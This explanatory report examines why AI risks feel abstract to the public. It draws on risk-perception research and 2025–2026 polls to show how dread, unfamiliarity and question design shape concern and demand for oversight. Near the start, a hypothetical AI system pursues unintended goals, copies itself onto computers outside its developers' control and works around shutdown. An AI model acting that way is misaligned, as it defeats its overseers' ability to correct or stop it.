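# Why AI risks feel abstract to the public and what that means for oversight

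## What risk perception research studies and what "abstract" can mean

Risk perception is people's judgement of how dangerous a hazard is, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments. The field grew out of disputes over nuclear power and chemicals in the 1960s and 1970s. Its best-known finding is that people judge danger by more than expected deaths or losses. They also consider how much they dread a hazard, how well they know it, whether they can see the harm and how near it feels. Artificial intelligence (AI) is difficult to study this way because the label covers both telephone fraud and, on some forecasts, human extinction. Commentators often say that the larger of these dangers feels "abstract" to the public. Whether they are right, and what that would mean for government regulation of AI companies, depends a good deal on what they mean by the word.

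One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She found nobody at the grocery store where he had promised to release her daughter, so she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that software can now clone a voice convincingly from as little as three seconds of recorded speech.

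Another case is still hypothetical. A company trains an AI system that can do most of its own engineering work. The system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, copies itself to computers they do not control, and works around their attempts to shut it down. The result might be an expensive clean-up or millions of deaths.

Most people will feel the danger in the first case immediately but will have to reason their way to it in the second. The size of the loss cannot explain this difference, because the second case could involve the larger loss. According to SecureWorld's *FBI*, a summary of the bureau's crime figures for 2025, "distress scams" of the kind that caught Del Mastro cost Americans a little over $5 million that year. People may be discounting the escape because it is speculative while the fraud is certain, which would be sensible. It is also possible that a crying voice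 on the telephone moves them in a way that no probability could. Much of the research on risk perception tries to tell these two explanations apart.

### Hazard, risk and the perception of risk

A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm, and risk is the chance and size of that harm. Voice-cloning software is a hazard. The risk it poses to a given family depends on how often criminals use it and how much they take. People confuse the two words so often that EU lawmakers mentioned the problem in the preamble to a 2019 regulation on food safety, and Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021) wrote *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* partly to help the European Commission clear it up. The confusion matters for AI as well. "AI could kill everyone" describes a hazard, and it becomes a statement about risk only when somebody says how likely that is.

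In technical work the two parts of risk combine by multiplication:

risk = probability of the harm × magnitude of the harm

By this formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people counts the same as the certain loss of a thousand lives. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, contrast this understanding with a second one, in which people construct a risk from their values and circumstances as well as its physical facts. They add that one could then regard technical assessment as another kind of risk perception, which experts have systematised to make it as objective as possible. Some views of a risk can still be better than others, since Del Mastro lost $5,400 however one construes it. The case for treating technical assessment as a kind of perception is stronger where there is no record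 of past accidents to count, as with the escape of an AI system, because experts too must then rely on judgement for much of their answer.

In this report, near-term harms are harms from AI that are already occurring or that people expect soon, such as fraud, discrimination, job loss and injury to vulnerable users. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a vast scale, such as millions of deaths, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. The usual contrast between "near-term" and "catastrophic" is loose, because a catastrophe could also come soon. Oversight means the rules, testing, inspection, reporting and enforcement that governments and independent bodies use to check those who develop and deploy AI.

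### How safe is safe enough?

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an article in *Science* asking how safe is safe enough, a question that fights over new technology had made urgent. He used accident and economic statistics, rather than asking the public, to infer which trade-offs between risk and benefit people accept. This method, called revealed preferences, assumes that society has already arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of its common activities.

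*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises two of Starr's conclusions that others repeated for years. The first is that the risk people accept from an activity rises roughly with the cube of its benefit, so they will accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The second is that, for the same benefit, the public will accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

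The geneticist Joshua Lederberg attacked Starr's method within months. In The Washington Post's *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970), he complained that scientists had rarely done the applied research needed to establish the hazards of environmental radiation and pesticide residues, and that Starr was calculating with shaky data. Starr had estimated that conventional electricity caused four deaths a year for each large power station. By that measure, a nuclear plant whose accidents each caused ten fatal cancers would do no worse if it ran for two and a half years between accidents. Lederberg thought this was the wrong question. Nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and the calculation left out fetal injury and genetic mutation. He also saw a difference in kind between the two risks, since he could buy safer wiring for his own house but was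 "not sure where I could emigrate" to protect himself from a nuclear plant.

Starr answered six days later in a letter from UCLA (1970). He wrote that he had meant to describe the historical balance between benefit and risk, not to advocate nuclear power, and that counting deaths was only the first phase of a fuller study. He had included the power-station exercise to show that owners may need more safety to protect their investment than the public demands. He also said that Lederberg's remark about wiring was directly relevant to the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure, a principal point of the paper. The two men agreed more on this point than their tone suggests. The distinction also applies fairly easily to AI. A family can agree on a code word to defeat a cloned voice, as a researcher advises in Arshad's article, but no household precaution can protect them from an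 AI system that its own developers cannot control.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that his formulas did not hold up. Part of his evidence for the cube law was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the basic wage of about $2 an hour, the remaining pay, which compensated for danger, rose roughly linearly with risk. For voluntary activities overall, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary ones it was about the sixth power, but that curve rested on only three data points after they excluded natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Because the two curves crossed, any fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk looked speculative. The results also depended on uncertain inputs. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while another reasonable method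 gave $100. Otway and Cohen noted that Starr himself had hedged his results, and said they objected mainly to readers who treated them as laws of behaviour.

Better data would not have solved a deeper problem. Accident statistics record how dangerous an activity was, but not how dangerous people believed it to be when they took it up. According to Otway and Cohen, that belief determines acceptance. To find out what people believe, researchers have to ask them.

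In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly, using a questionnaire instead of accident tables, and called the results expressed preferences. Many similar studies followed, including those in which people rated risks for dread and familiarity, which researchers used to map public fear. Starr had assumed that people were content with the balance society had struck between risks and benefits, but Slovic and colleagues report that people who answered the questionnaires thought current risks were too high for most activities. Respondents did accept more risk from activities they saw as highly beneficial, but voluntariness was only one of several qualities that mattered to them, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

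In the same studies, lay people estimated yearly deaths from various hazards somewhat as the technical estimates did. But when they judged "risk", they also considered other factors, such as the threat to future generations, so their judgements differed from their own death estimates. Experts' judgements of risk stayed close to the death counts. These findings challenge the view that public fears come from ignorance. Some disagreements over risk may be about what the word means.

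Asking people about risk also has a drawback. Otway and Cohen granted that revealed preferences at least come from decisions people actually made, whereas people who answer a questionnaire give up nothing by their answers. The same drawback applies to polls about AI.

### Four things "abstract" can mean

When someone calls AI risk abstract, they may mean that it is unfamiliar, because people have no past experience to compare it with. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from his company's chief financial officer, and he suspected phishing, an attempt to trick him into making a payment. He then joined a video call with several people who looked and sounded like his colleagues, dropped his doubts, and paid out about $25.6 million. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation. He knew to watch for phishing but did not know about this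 kind of fraud.

They may mean instead that the harm is unseen, which can be true even when it is large and near. Arshad cites a survey which estimated that scams took money from 15 million American adults in 2025, and in which 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. If each victim was scammed once, that is about 1.8 million people. The FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses for the same year, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It had not published a figure for such losses before. The survey and FBI figures measure different things, and many victims of any crime never report it. But as Arshad points out, victims do not always realise that AI played a part, which would lower both counts.

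A third meaning is distance. An event can feel remote because it lies years ahead, will happen in another country or to other kinds of people, or seems unlikely. For example, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 and found that they opposed a ban on job automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most present. Two industries are limited evidence, and voters may have had other reasons for singling them out, but the pattern is what one would expect if people judge a threat differently once it has arrived somewhere.

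Finally, a risk can be hard to imagine. Del Mastro's ordeal is easy to picture because it involved a voice, a sum of money and a grocery store. Human extinction through loss of control over AI has no agreed sequence of events, and it would have too many victims for anyone to picture. A person may accept every step of an argument that it could happen and still be unable to imagine it.

A risk can be abstract in one of these senses but not in another, and the senses are easy to confuse. Films about rebellious machines have given many people a picture of AI catastrophe, so they may be able to imagine it and still feel that it is distant. Now suppose a screening program marks down a job applicant because of her age. The harm is happening now, it affects her personally, and she could easily imagine it. But she gets the same rejection letter as everyone else, so the discrimination is abstract to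 her in the sense that she cannot see it. One therefore cannot assume that near-term harms are concrete and catastrophic risks abstract. The distinction also matters for remedies, because a public register of incidents might expose hidden discrimination but would do little to help anyone picture an event without precedent.

### Concern, likelihood and salience

The claim that "the public does not take AI risk seriously" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of three things pollsters measure. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a specific risk. Judged likelihood is how probable they think the harm is. Salience is how high an issue ranks among all the problems they consider important.

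A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred may still be very concerned about it because so much is at stake. A retired accountant may think AI is nearly certain to replace accountants and not be worried at all. Salience differs from both likelihood and concern because issues compete for it. Respondents can say they are concerned about twenty risks, but if a pollster asks for their top two issues, AI is counted only if they name it instead of an issue like the cost of living or health care.

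In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked it among their top two issues. Some 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, so only about 2% did both. The other roughly 4% who ranked AI that high presumably had different concerns about it. The headline's "don't care" goes further than these numbers support. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, suggest that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. That may be true, but voters who fear AI and worry more about next month's rent would give the same answers.

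Polls from autumn 2026 complicate the claim that the public does not take AI risk seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

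## How worried people say they are and how high they rank AI

That 73% from the Quinnipiac University Poll combines the 38% of American adults who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can easily agree with a statement that hedged.

The phrase also doesn't specify how the threat would arise. One respondent may be thinking of a system that escapes its developers, another of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Neither the 73% nor the 33% therefore shows how many people fear rogue AI. The 73% may include people who worry only about human misuse, and the 33% leaves out anyone who worries about both but chose misuse. CBS News'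 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, when asked directly in September, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. It is hard to believe that one American in six is almost certain that humanity is doomed. Some may have meant only that a risk almost certainly exists, and others may have picked the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI. In The Argument's survey a few months earlier, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, well below the 37% who chose one of Public First's two strongest answers.

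Even more people said the government should act. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The parties differed more over speed, with about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast.

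### What has changed since 2021

All four of these polls came during or just after a run of public warnings about AI, some from the heads of AI companies, so they may have caught a peak in concern. Pew Research Center has asked Americans over a longer period whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026), compared with 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Nearly all the increase came earlier, from 38% in December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% in the summer of 2023.

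Overall concern stayed flat because opposite shifts in two age groups nearly cancel out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. Young adults also use AI a great deal, so lack of contact with the technology is unlikely to explain their worry.

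Pew's question is about daily life, and a person's answer may have little to do with their views on extinction. On a similar Quinnipiac question, 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to make their everyday lives worse on balance, compared with 53% in September. The warnings hardly changed this expectation, though they may have affected fears about human survival.

In Pew's surveys, the share of people who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a comparable figure of 27% for technology in general, up seven points from a year before. Tamilla Triantoro,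 a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggests that people would rather predict a tougher job market than picture themselves losing out in it. She may be right, but the two answers are also compatible. If AI eliminated one job in five, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of those who thought their own job was safe.

### Where AI ranks among other problems

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The paper argues for campaigns to mobilise the public over AI, and a low ranking supports that argument. Gallup, an American polling company with no such campaign to run, reports even lower figures.

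Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list of answers, and people can name more than one problem. An answer about AI would most naturally fall under "Advancement of computers/technology". In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer in that category (Gallup, 2026), which is about five people at most in a sample of 1,200. The category reached 1% in April and stayed below 0.5% in every other month of the year. In July, 28% of respondents named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, and 11% the high cost of living.

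People may consider a problem serious even if very few name it in response to this question. Only 1% named the environment or climate change in July, and 1% named terrorism. War in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February to 8% in April, when the United States was at war with Iran, and fell back to 3% by July. Since even a war got no higher than 8%, AI was unlikely to reach 20% because of a forecast. But the war figures also show that answers change quickly when something happens, and through July nothing about AI had caused such a change.

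In early October, after September's warnings, inflation was still the issue Americans most often called their most important, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). It had held that position for four years, and its importance had reached a new high. At the end of the month, days before the midterm elections, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) had asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation was included by 93% of them, and AI or data centres by 6%.

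So AI had still not joined the leading issues in October, which is what matters most for an election. It is quite possible that the share of Americans naming AI rose by a smaller amount after September. An increase from almost nothing to 4% would be a large change, but inflation would still have topped the list.

These rankings probably understate how much AI matters to people, because they may describe their worries about it as worries about something else. A copywriter who has lost her clients to a chatbot might tell Gallup that the most important problem is unemployment. Data centres have become prominent in several major political races, Fortune reports, and in Quinnipiac's March poll 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community. Of those opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, and a voter with that complaint may well name "the cost of living" as the most important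 problem. More broadly, Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as one of a set of economic and social pressures that are making life less stable, rather than as a problem in itself.

Gallup has also asked people in 107 countries about their country's most important problem, interviewing about 1,000 people in each between March and October 2025. The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Politics ranked first in the United States and only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). American priorities are therefore a poor guide to those of other countries, but AI is not at the top in either case. There is less evidence on how worried people outside the United States are about AI. Only 31% of respondents in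 the Seismic survey were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but doubting that is a much milder view than fearing extinction.

### How the question shapes the answer

Quinnipiac found that a majority of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey with Bentley University, only 39% thought AI did more harm than good. This is probably mainly because Gallup let people answer that it did equal amounts of each, and 52% did. In Quinnipiac's polls 34% expected more good than harm, but in Gallup's only 9% did. The optimists therefore seem less committed than the pessimists, since most of them choose a middle answer when there is one. This comparison is rough, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life.

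Support for halting AI development also varies with the options pollsters offer. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Campaigners and lobbyists could each truthfully cite only the figure that suits them. CBS News' summary, that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, fits both polls better than either the 48% or the 30% figure alone.

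The order of questions also affects people's answers. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, ran an experiment on 1,352 Americans, who each rated one of four hazards: tornadoes, heatwaves, lead contamination or poor air quality. People who were first asked how risky the hazard was rated it 4.08 out of 5 on average. Those who first answered specific questions about its likelihood and consequences rated it 3.74. Ratings of consequences, which included how concerned people were, also fell from 3.29 to 2.98 when the questions about likelihood came first. Ratings of likelihood were the same in either order.

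A pollster who asks about human extinction without any preamble will therefore probably record more concern than one who first asks how likely it is. The exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for AI, because a person can recall how often tornadoes strike her town, which may calm her, but has no such record for the loss of control over AI. The effects were also modest. A shift of a third of a point on a five-point scale might take several percentage points off Quinnipiac's 73%, but it is unlikely to turn a majority that large into a minority. Pollsters can deal more easily with the effects of answer order. Pew rotates "more excited" and "more concerned", and AP-NORC reverses the options for half its sample on questions such as presidential approval.

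Careful design does not remove the drawback Otway and Cohen saw in questionnaires, that people give up nothing by answering. Even the 86% who would accept slower development for the sake of safety standards were mostly agreeing to a burden on companies. Ranking questions are stricter, but they are also hypothetical, because nobody had to pay more tax or change a vote to answer them.

People may also not be thinking about survival when they answer the survival question. In March, when Quinnipiac asked "How concerned are you about AI", 38% were very concerned. In September, when it asked about a threat to humanity's existence, the figure was again 38%. Fear of extinction may have risen to match general unease between the two polls, but it is at least as likely that many people have one overall feeling about AI and report it whatever the pollster asks. If so, the 73% is good evidence that Americans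 distrust AI but weaker evidence that they have thought about extinction.

Any explanation of public attitudes toward AI has to fit several facts. Most Americans say they are worried about AI and want the government to act. They worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, and they rank the whole subject far below the cost of living. Indifference would explain the low ranking but not the demand for safety standards, and fear of AI acting alone would not explain the greater worry about misuse.

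Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told The Associated Press that he worried most that AI would put people, including him, out of work. He could picture "a train of self-driving trucks" on the interstate at all hours. He brought up *The Terminator* when talking about machines that kill everybody, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

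## Dread and the unknown: how people rate hazards and where AI falls

Theusch felt he could not control AI, and he had little choice about being exposed to it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some hazards frighten the public more than others that kill as many people. Using a method called the psychometric paradigm, they ask people to rate many hazards on the same set of qualities, including control and choice, and then look for patterns in the ratings.

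People's ratings of hazards repeatedly fall into two clusters. Dread risk covers how feared, uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic a hazard seems. Unknown risk covers how new, unobservable, poorly understood and delayed in its effects it seems. Unknown risk includes much of what people mean when they call AI abstract. If abstractness makes people complacent, we would expect them to worry less about hazards that score high on unknown risk. The ratings partly support this idea, but less than they first appear to.

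### From ratings to a map

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged the risk of dying from each item, giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. The others judged benefits in the same way. Both groups then said whether each item's current level of risk was acceptable and, if not, how much safer the item should be. Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities.

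Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe how they repeated the study in 2013 with the same 30 items and 75 Americans whom they found online. They published enough detail for anyone to follow the method from start to finish. These are their average ratings for three of the hazards:

| Quality (meaning of 1 → meaning of 7) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
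|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary → involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Immediate → delayed | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Known → unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Known → unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Uncontrollable → controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| New → old | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Kills one at a time → kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Calm → dread | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Certain not to be fatal → certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
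| *Perceived risk (least risky item = 10)* | *64* | *50* | *20* |

The nine qualities overlap a good deal. People who rate a hazard as voluntary, for example, tend to rate it as controllable and well known too. Principal component analysis takes advantage of this overlap. It finds the weighted sum of the nine ratings that captures as much as possible of the difference between hazards. It then finds another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left. A hazard's score on either component is

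score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

where each z is the distance of the hazard's rating on one quality from the average for all 30 hazards, in standard deviations, and each w is the weight of that quality. In 2013 two such scores captured 84% of the variation in the ratings, so one can replace nine numbers with two and lose fairly little. The scores then serve as coordinates on a map.

The analysis produces the weights, but researchers must use them to choose names for the components. In 2013, the "unknown" component gave high scores to hazards that people rated as new, delayed in effect, and poorly understood by science and by those exposed. The other component gave high scores to hazards that people rated as dreaded, uncontrollable, fatal, and likely to kill many at once.

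Applying these weights to the ratings in the table puts nuclear power about 5.3 units above the average hazard on dread and 1.5 above it on the unknown. Motor vehicles are 0.5 above average on dread and 1.5 below on the unknown. X-rays are 0.3 below average on dread but 2.2 above on the unknown. The larger map in Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987), based on 18 qualities, had much the same arrangement. Nuclear reactor accidents ranked high on both dread and the unknown, while diagnostic X-rays were unknown but not much dreaded. Slovic and colleagues classed automobiles as known and not dreaded. Clahsen and colleagues add that a third component, the number of people exposed, has appeared repeatedly, though the usual map omits it.

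### What the positions predict

The last step is to see whether a hazard's position predicts how risky people think it is. Fox-Glassman and Weber fitted a simple regression to their 30 hazards:

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.36 × dread − 4.48 × unknown

A hazard that is average on both components has a predicted risk of 35.3. Each additional unit of dread raises the prediction by 4.36 points, and each additional unit of the unknown lowers it by 4.48. The equation predicts about 52 for nuclear power, which people rated 64, 44 for motor vehicles, which they rated 50, and 24 for X-rays, which they rated 20. Across all 30 hazards, it accounts for about 60% of the variation in perceived risk, which is respectable for an equation with two predictors.

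The minus sign is surprising if one expects people to fear what they do not understand. But it is weak evidence that abstract dangers don't worry people, because the "unknown" component in these data also gave high scores to hazards that people thought unlikely to be fatal. The least understood items on the list included food colouring, contraceptives and spray cans, which people understandably rated as less risky than handguns. Almost nothing on the list was both very poorly understood and very deadly, so we can't tell from these data how people judge that combination.

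Loss of control over AI would be such a combination. The highest average on the "unknown to science" scale in 2013 was 3.2 out of 7, for food colouring. Experts still disagree about whether and how AI systems could escape human control, so respondents would probably rate this hazard well above 3.2. It would then lie outside the range of hazards from which Fox-Glassman and Weber derived their equation, and there is no good reason to trust the equation's minus sign for it.

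Seeing a hazard as risky is also different from wanting the government to act on it. Slovic and colleagues found that dread mattered most in whether people wanted action. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. The unknown component predicted these preferences less well. If this holds for AI, people who dread what it might do could demand rules for it without understanding the technology. The large majority for safety standards in Quinnipiac's September poll is consistent with this explanation, but also with several others, including distrust of AI companies.

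The 2013 replication, however, found no statistically significant link between perceived risk and demand for action. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the hazards they thought riskiest. The correlation was 0.75 among those who had first judged benefits and 0.66 among those who had first judged risks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.19. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet the average respondent thought their present level of risk was about acceptable.

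That average may hide political disagreement if respondents who wanted handguns to be far safer were cancelled out by others who thought they could be riskier. Many of the 30 hazards may also have become safer since 1978, so that people saw less need to act. The share of judgements that a hazard should be safer fell from half in 1978 to about a quarter in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber also acknowledge that the samples were small and differed in their make-up. Even so, the link between dread and perceived risk has held up better than the link between perceived risk and demand for action, so fear of AI may not automatically turn into support for regulation.

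Hazards' positions on the map also change. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both components. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown component, but it was still the most dreaded. Commercial aviation became less dreaded over the same period, while its accidents and deaths declined. Familiarity alone may do little to reduce dread, which would fit the rise in concern among young Americans who use AI heavily. But two surveys 35 years apart can't establish why any one hazard moved.

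### AI as one hazard among a thousand

The components depend on which hazards are rated, and thirty is a short list. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which contain ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on the same nine qualities. Together, the nine ratings predicted 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk among hazards not used to fit the model. This is strong evidence that the nine qualities help predict how risky people find a hazard.

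The evidence for a map with two axes is weaker. Two components again accounted for most of the variation in the ratings, at almost 80%, but nearly all of that came from the first. The first component resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, so it could account for about two-thirds of the variation in perceived risk. The second captured only slightly more variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match the old "unknown" factor. How new a hazard was and how well people knew it were at least as closely related to the first component as to the second.

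Across a long and varied list of hazards, dread looks like a robust dimension, while "the unknown" seems to be several loosely related ones. This fits the different meanings of "abstract", which may not go together either.

Hussain and colleagues also compared perceived risk with measures of the words used to name hazards, including how concrete a word is and how easily it brings an image to mind. The average correlation with perceived risk was 0.25 for these measures and 0.40 for measures of emotion, such as fear and sadness. They reported only the strength of these correlations, not their direction. Still, perceived risk seems to be more closely tied to the feeling a hazard's name arouses than to how concrete the name is.

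These ratings date from 2024 or earlier, but even a current single rating for "artificial intelligence" would be of limited use. Some respondents presumably thought of chatbots and others of killer robots, so the average doesn't measure how people see the risk of either.

More recent data show that perceived risk varies widely with the task. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland. Respondents said how far they would want AI rather than a human to do each of 17 tasks, then rated the risk of errors in each task from 0 to 100. Medical diagnosis scored 72, court judgments 71, choosing a job candidate 53, and composing a song 25.

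Perceived risk alone did not determine whether people would accept AI. Programming software scored 52 for risk, almost the same as choosing a job candidate. But on the scale from "100% human" to "100% AI", respondents put programming at 62 and hiring at 26, and 18% wanted no AI in hiring at all. They may have thought that a good hire depends on human judgement, or that a candidate deserves a human decision. A regulator who looked only at perceived risk would have missed most of the objection to AI in hiring.

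### Five AI harms on the nine scales

The numbers below illustrate how people might rate five harms from AI on the original scales. They are guesses, not survey results, and many could reasonably be a point or two higher or lower.

| Quality (1 → 7) | Voice-clone fraud | Biased hiring software | Job loss | AI-assisted pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary → involuntary | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
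| Immediate → delayed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Known → unknown to those exposed | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Known → unknown to science | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Uncontrollable → controllable | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| New → old | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Kills one at a time → many at once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Calm → dread | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Not fatal → fatal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

On these numbers, the pathogen would score well above nuclear power on dread. People have lived through a pandemic and can imagine another, and the idea that someone might cause one on purpose adds to the dread. Loss of control scores as high as the pathogen on most of the dread qualities, but it gets a 5 for gut-level dread because many people would think of it as science fiction. Loss of control is also newer and less well understood than the pathogen. If people do see the two hazards this way, it would help explain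 why more Americans were concerned about humans misusing AI than about autonomous AI agents.

Biased hiring software scores high on being unknown to its victims and beyond their control, but low on dread. Voice-clone fraud is frightening while it lasts, but families can take precautions against it. Job loss falls in between. The five scores for killing many people at once average 3.6, which does not describe any of them. Pollsters who ask about "AI" without specifying a use or harm get this kind of average.

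The table also shows a limitation of the scales, which researchers designed for hazards that kill. Asking whether biased hiring software kills people one at a time or many at once is close to meaningless, and the software gets a 1 for fatality however many careers it ruins. Most near-term harms from AI will score low on dread in a questionnaire like this, partly because people dread them less and partly because the questions are about death. To compare them fairly with catastrophic risks, researchers would need scales for lost income, humiliation and unfair treatment, and they would have to decide how to weigh those harms against deaths.

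### Feelings, benefits and likelihood

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements, such as "AI raises living standards", rather than about AI as a whole. Other statements concerned warfare, medical care, and AI that perceives humans as a threat. Each person saw a random 15 statements and rated how likely each was to come true within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The paper dates from December 2024, so its results, too, reflect earlier opinion about a technology that has changed a great deal since.

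Brauner and colleagues found that perceived benefit and risk together explained 96.4% of the variation in how people valued the scenarios:

value = 0.710 × benefit − 0.504 × risk

Benefits counted for somewhat more than risks in how people valued the scenarios. Of two scenarios that seemed equally risky, one that seemed a standard deviation more beneficial was valued 0.71 of a standard deviation higher. Of two that seemed equally beneficial, one that seemed a standard deviation riskier was valued about half a standard deviation lower. How likely people thought a scenario was had no significant relation to how they valued it.

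How good or bad an event would be does not depend on how likely it is, so this last result does not prove that people ignore probability. A person who thinks human extinction would be terrible should think so whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million. Probability ought to affect how much they worry and how much they would pay for protection, but Brauner and colleagues' question about value measured neither. The result does suggest that a more alarming forecast will not, by itself, change how people feel about the outcome it predicts.

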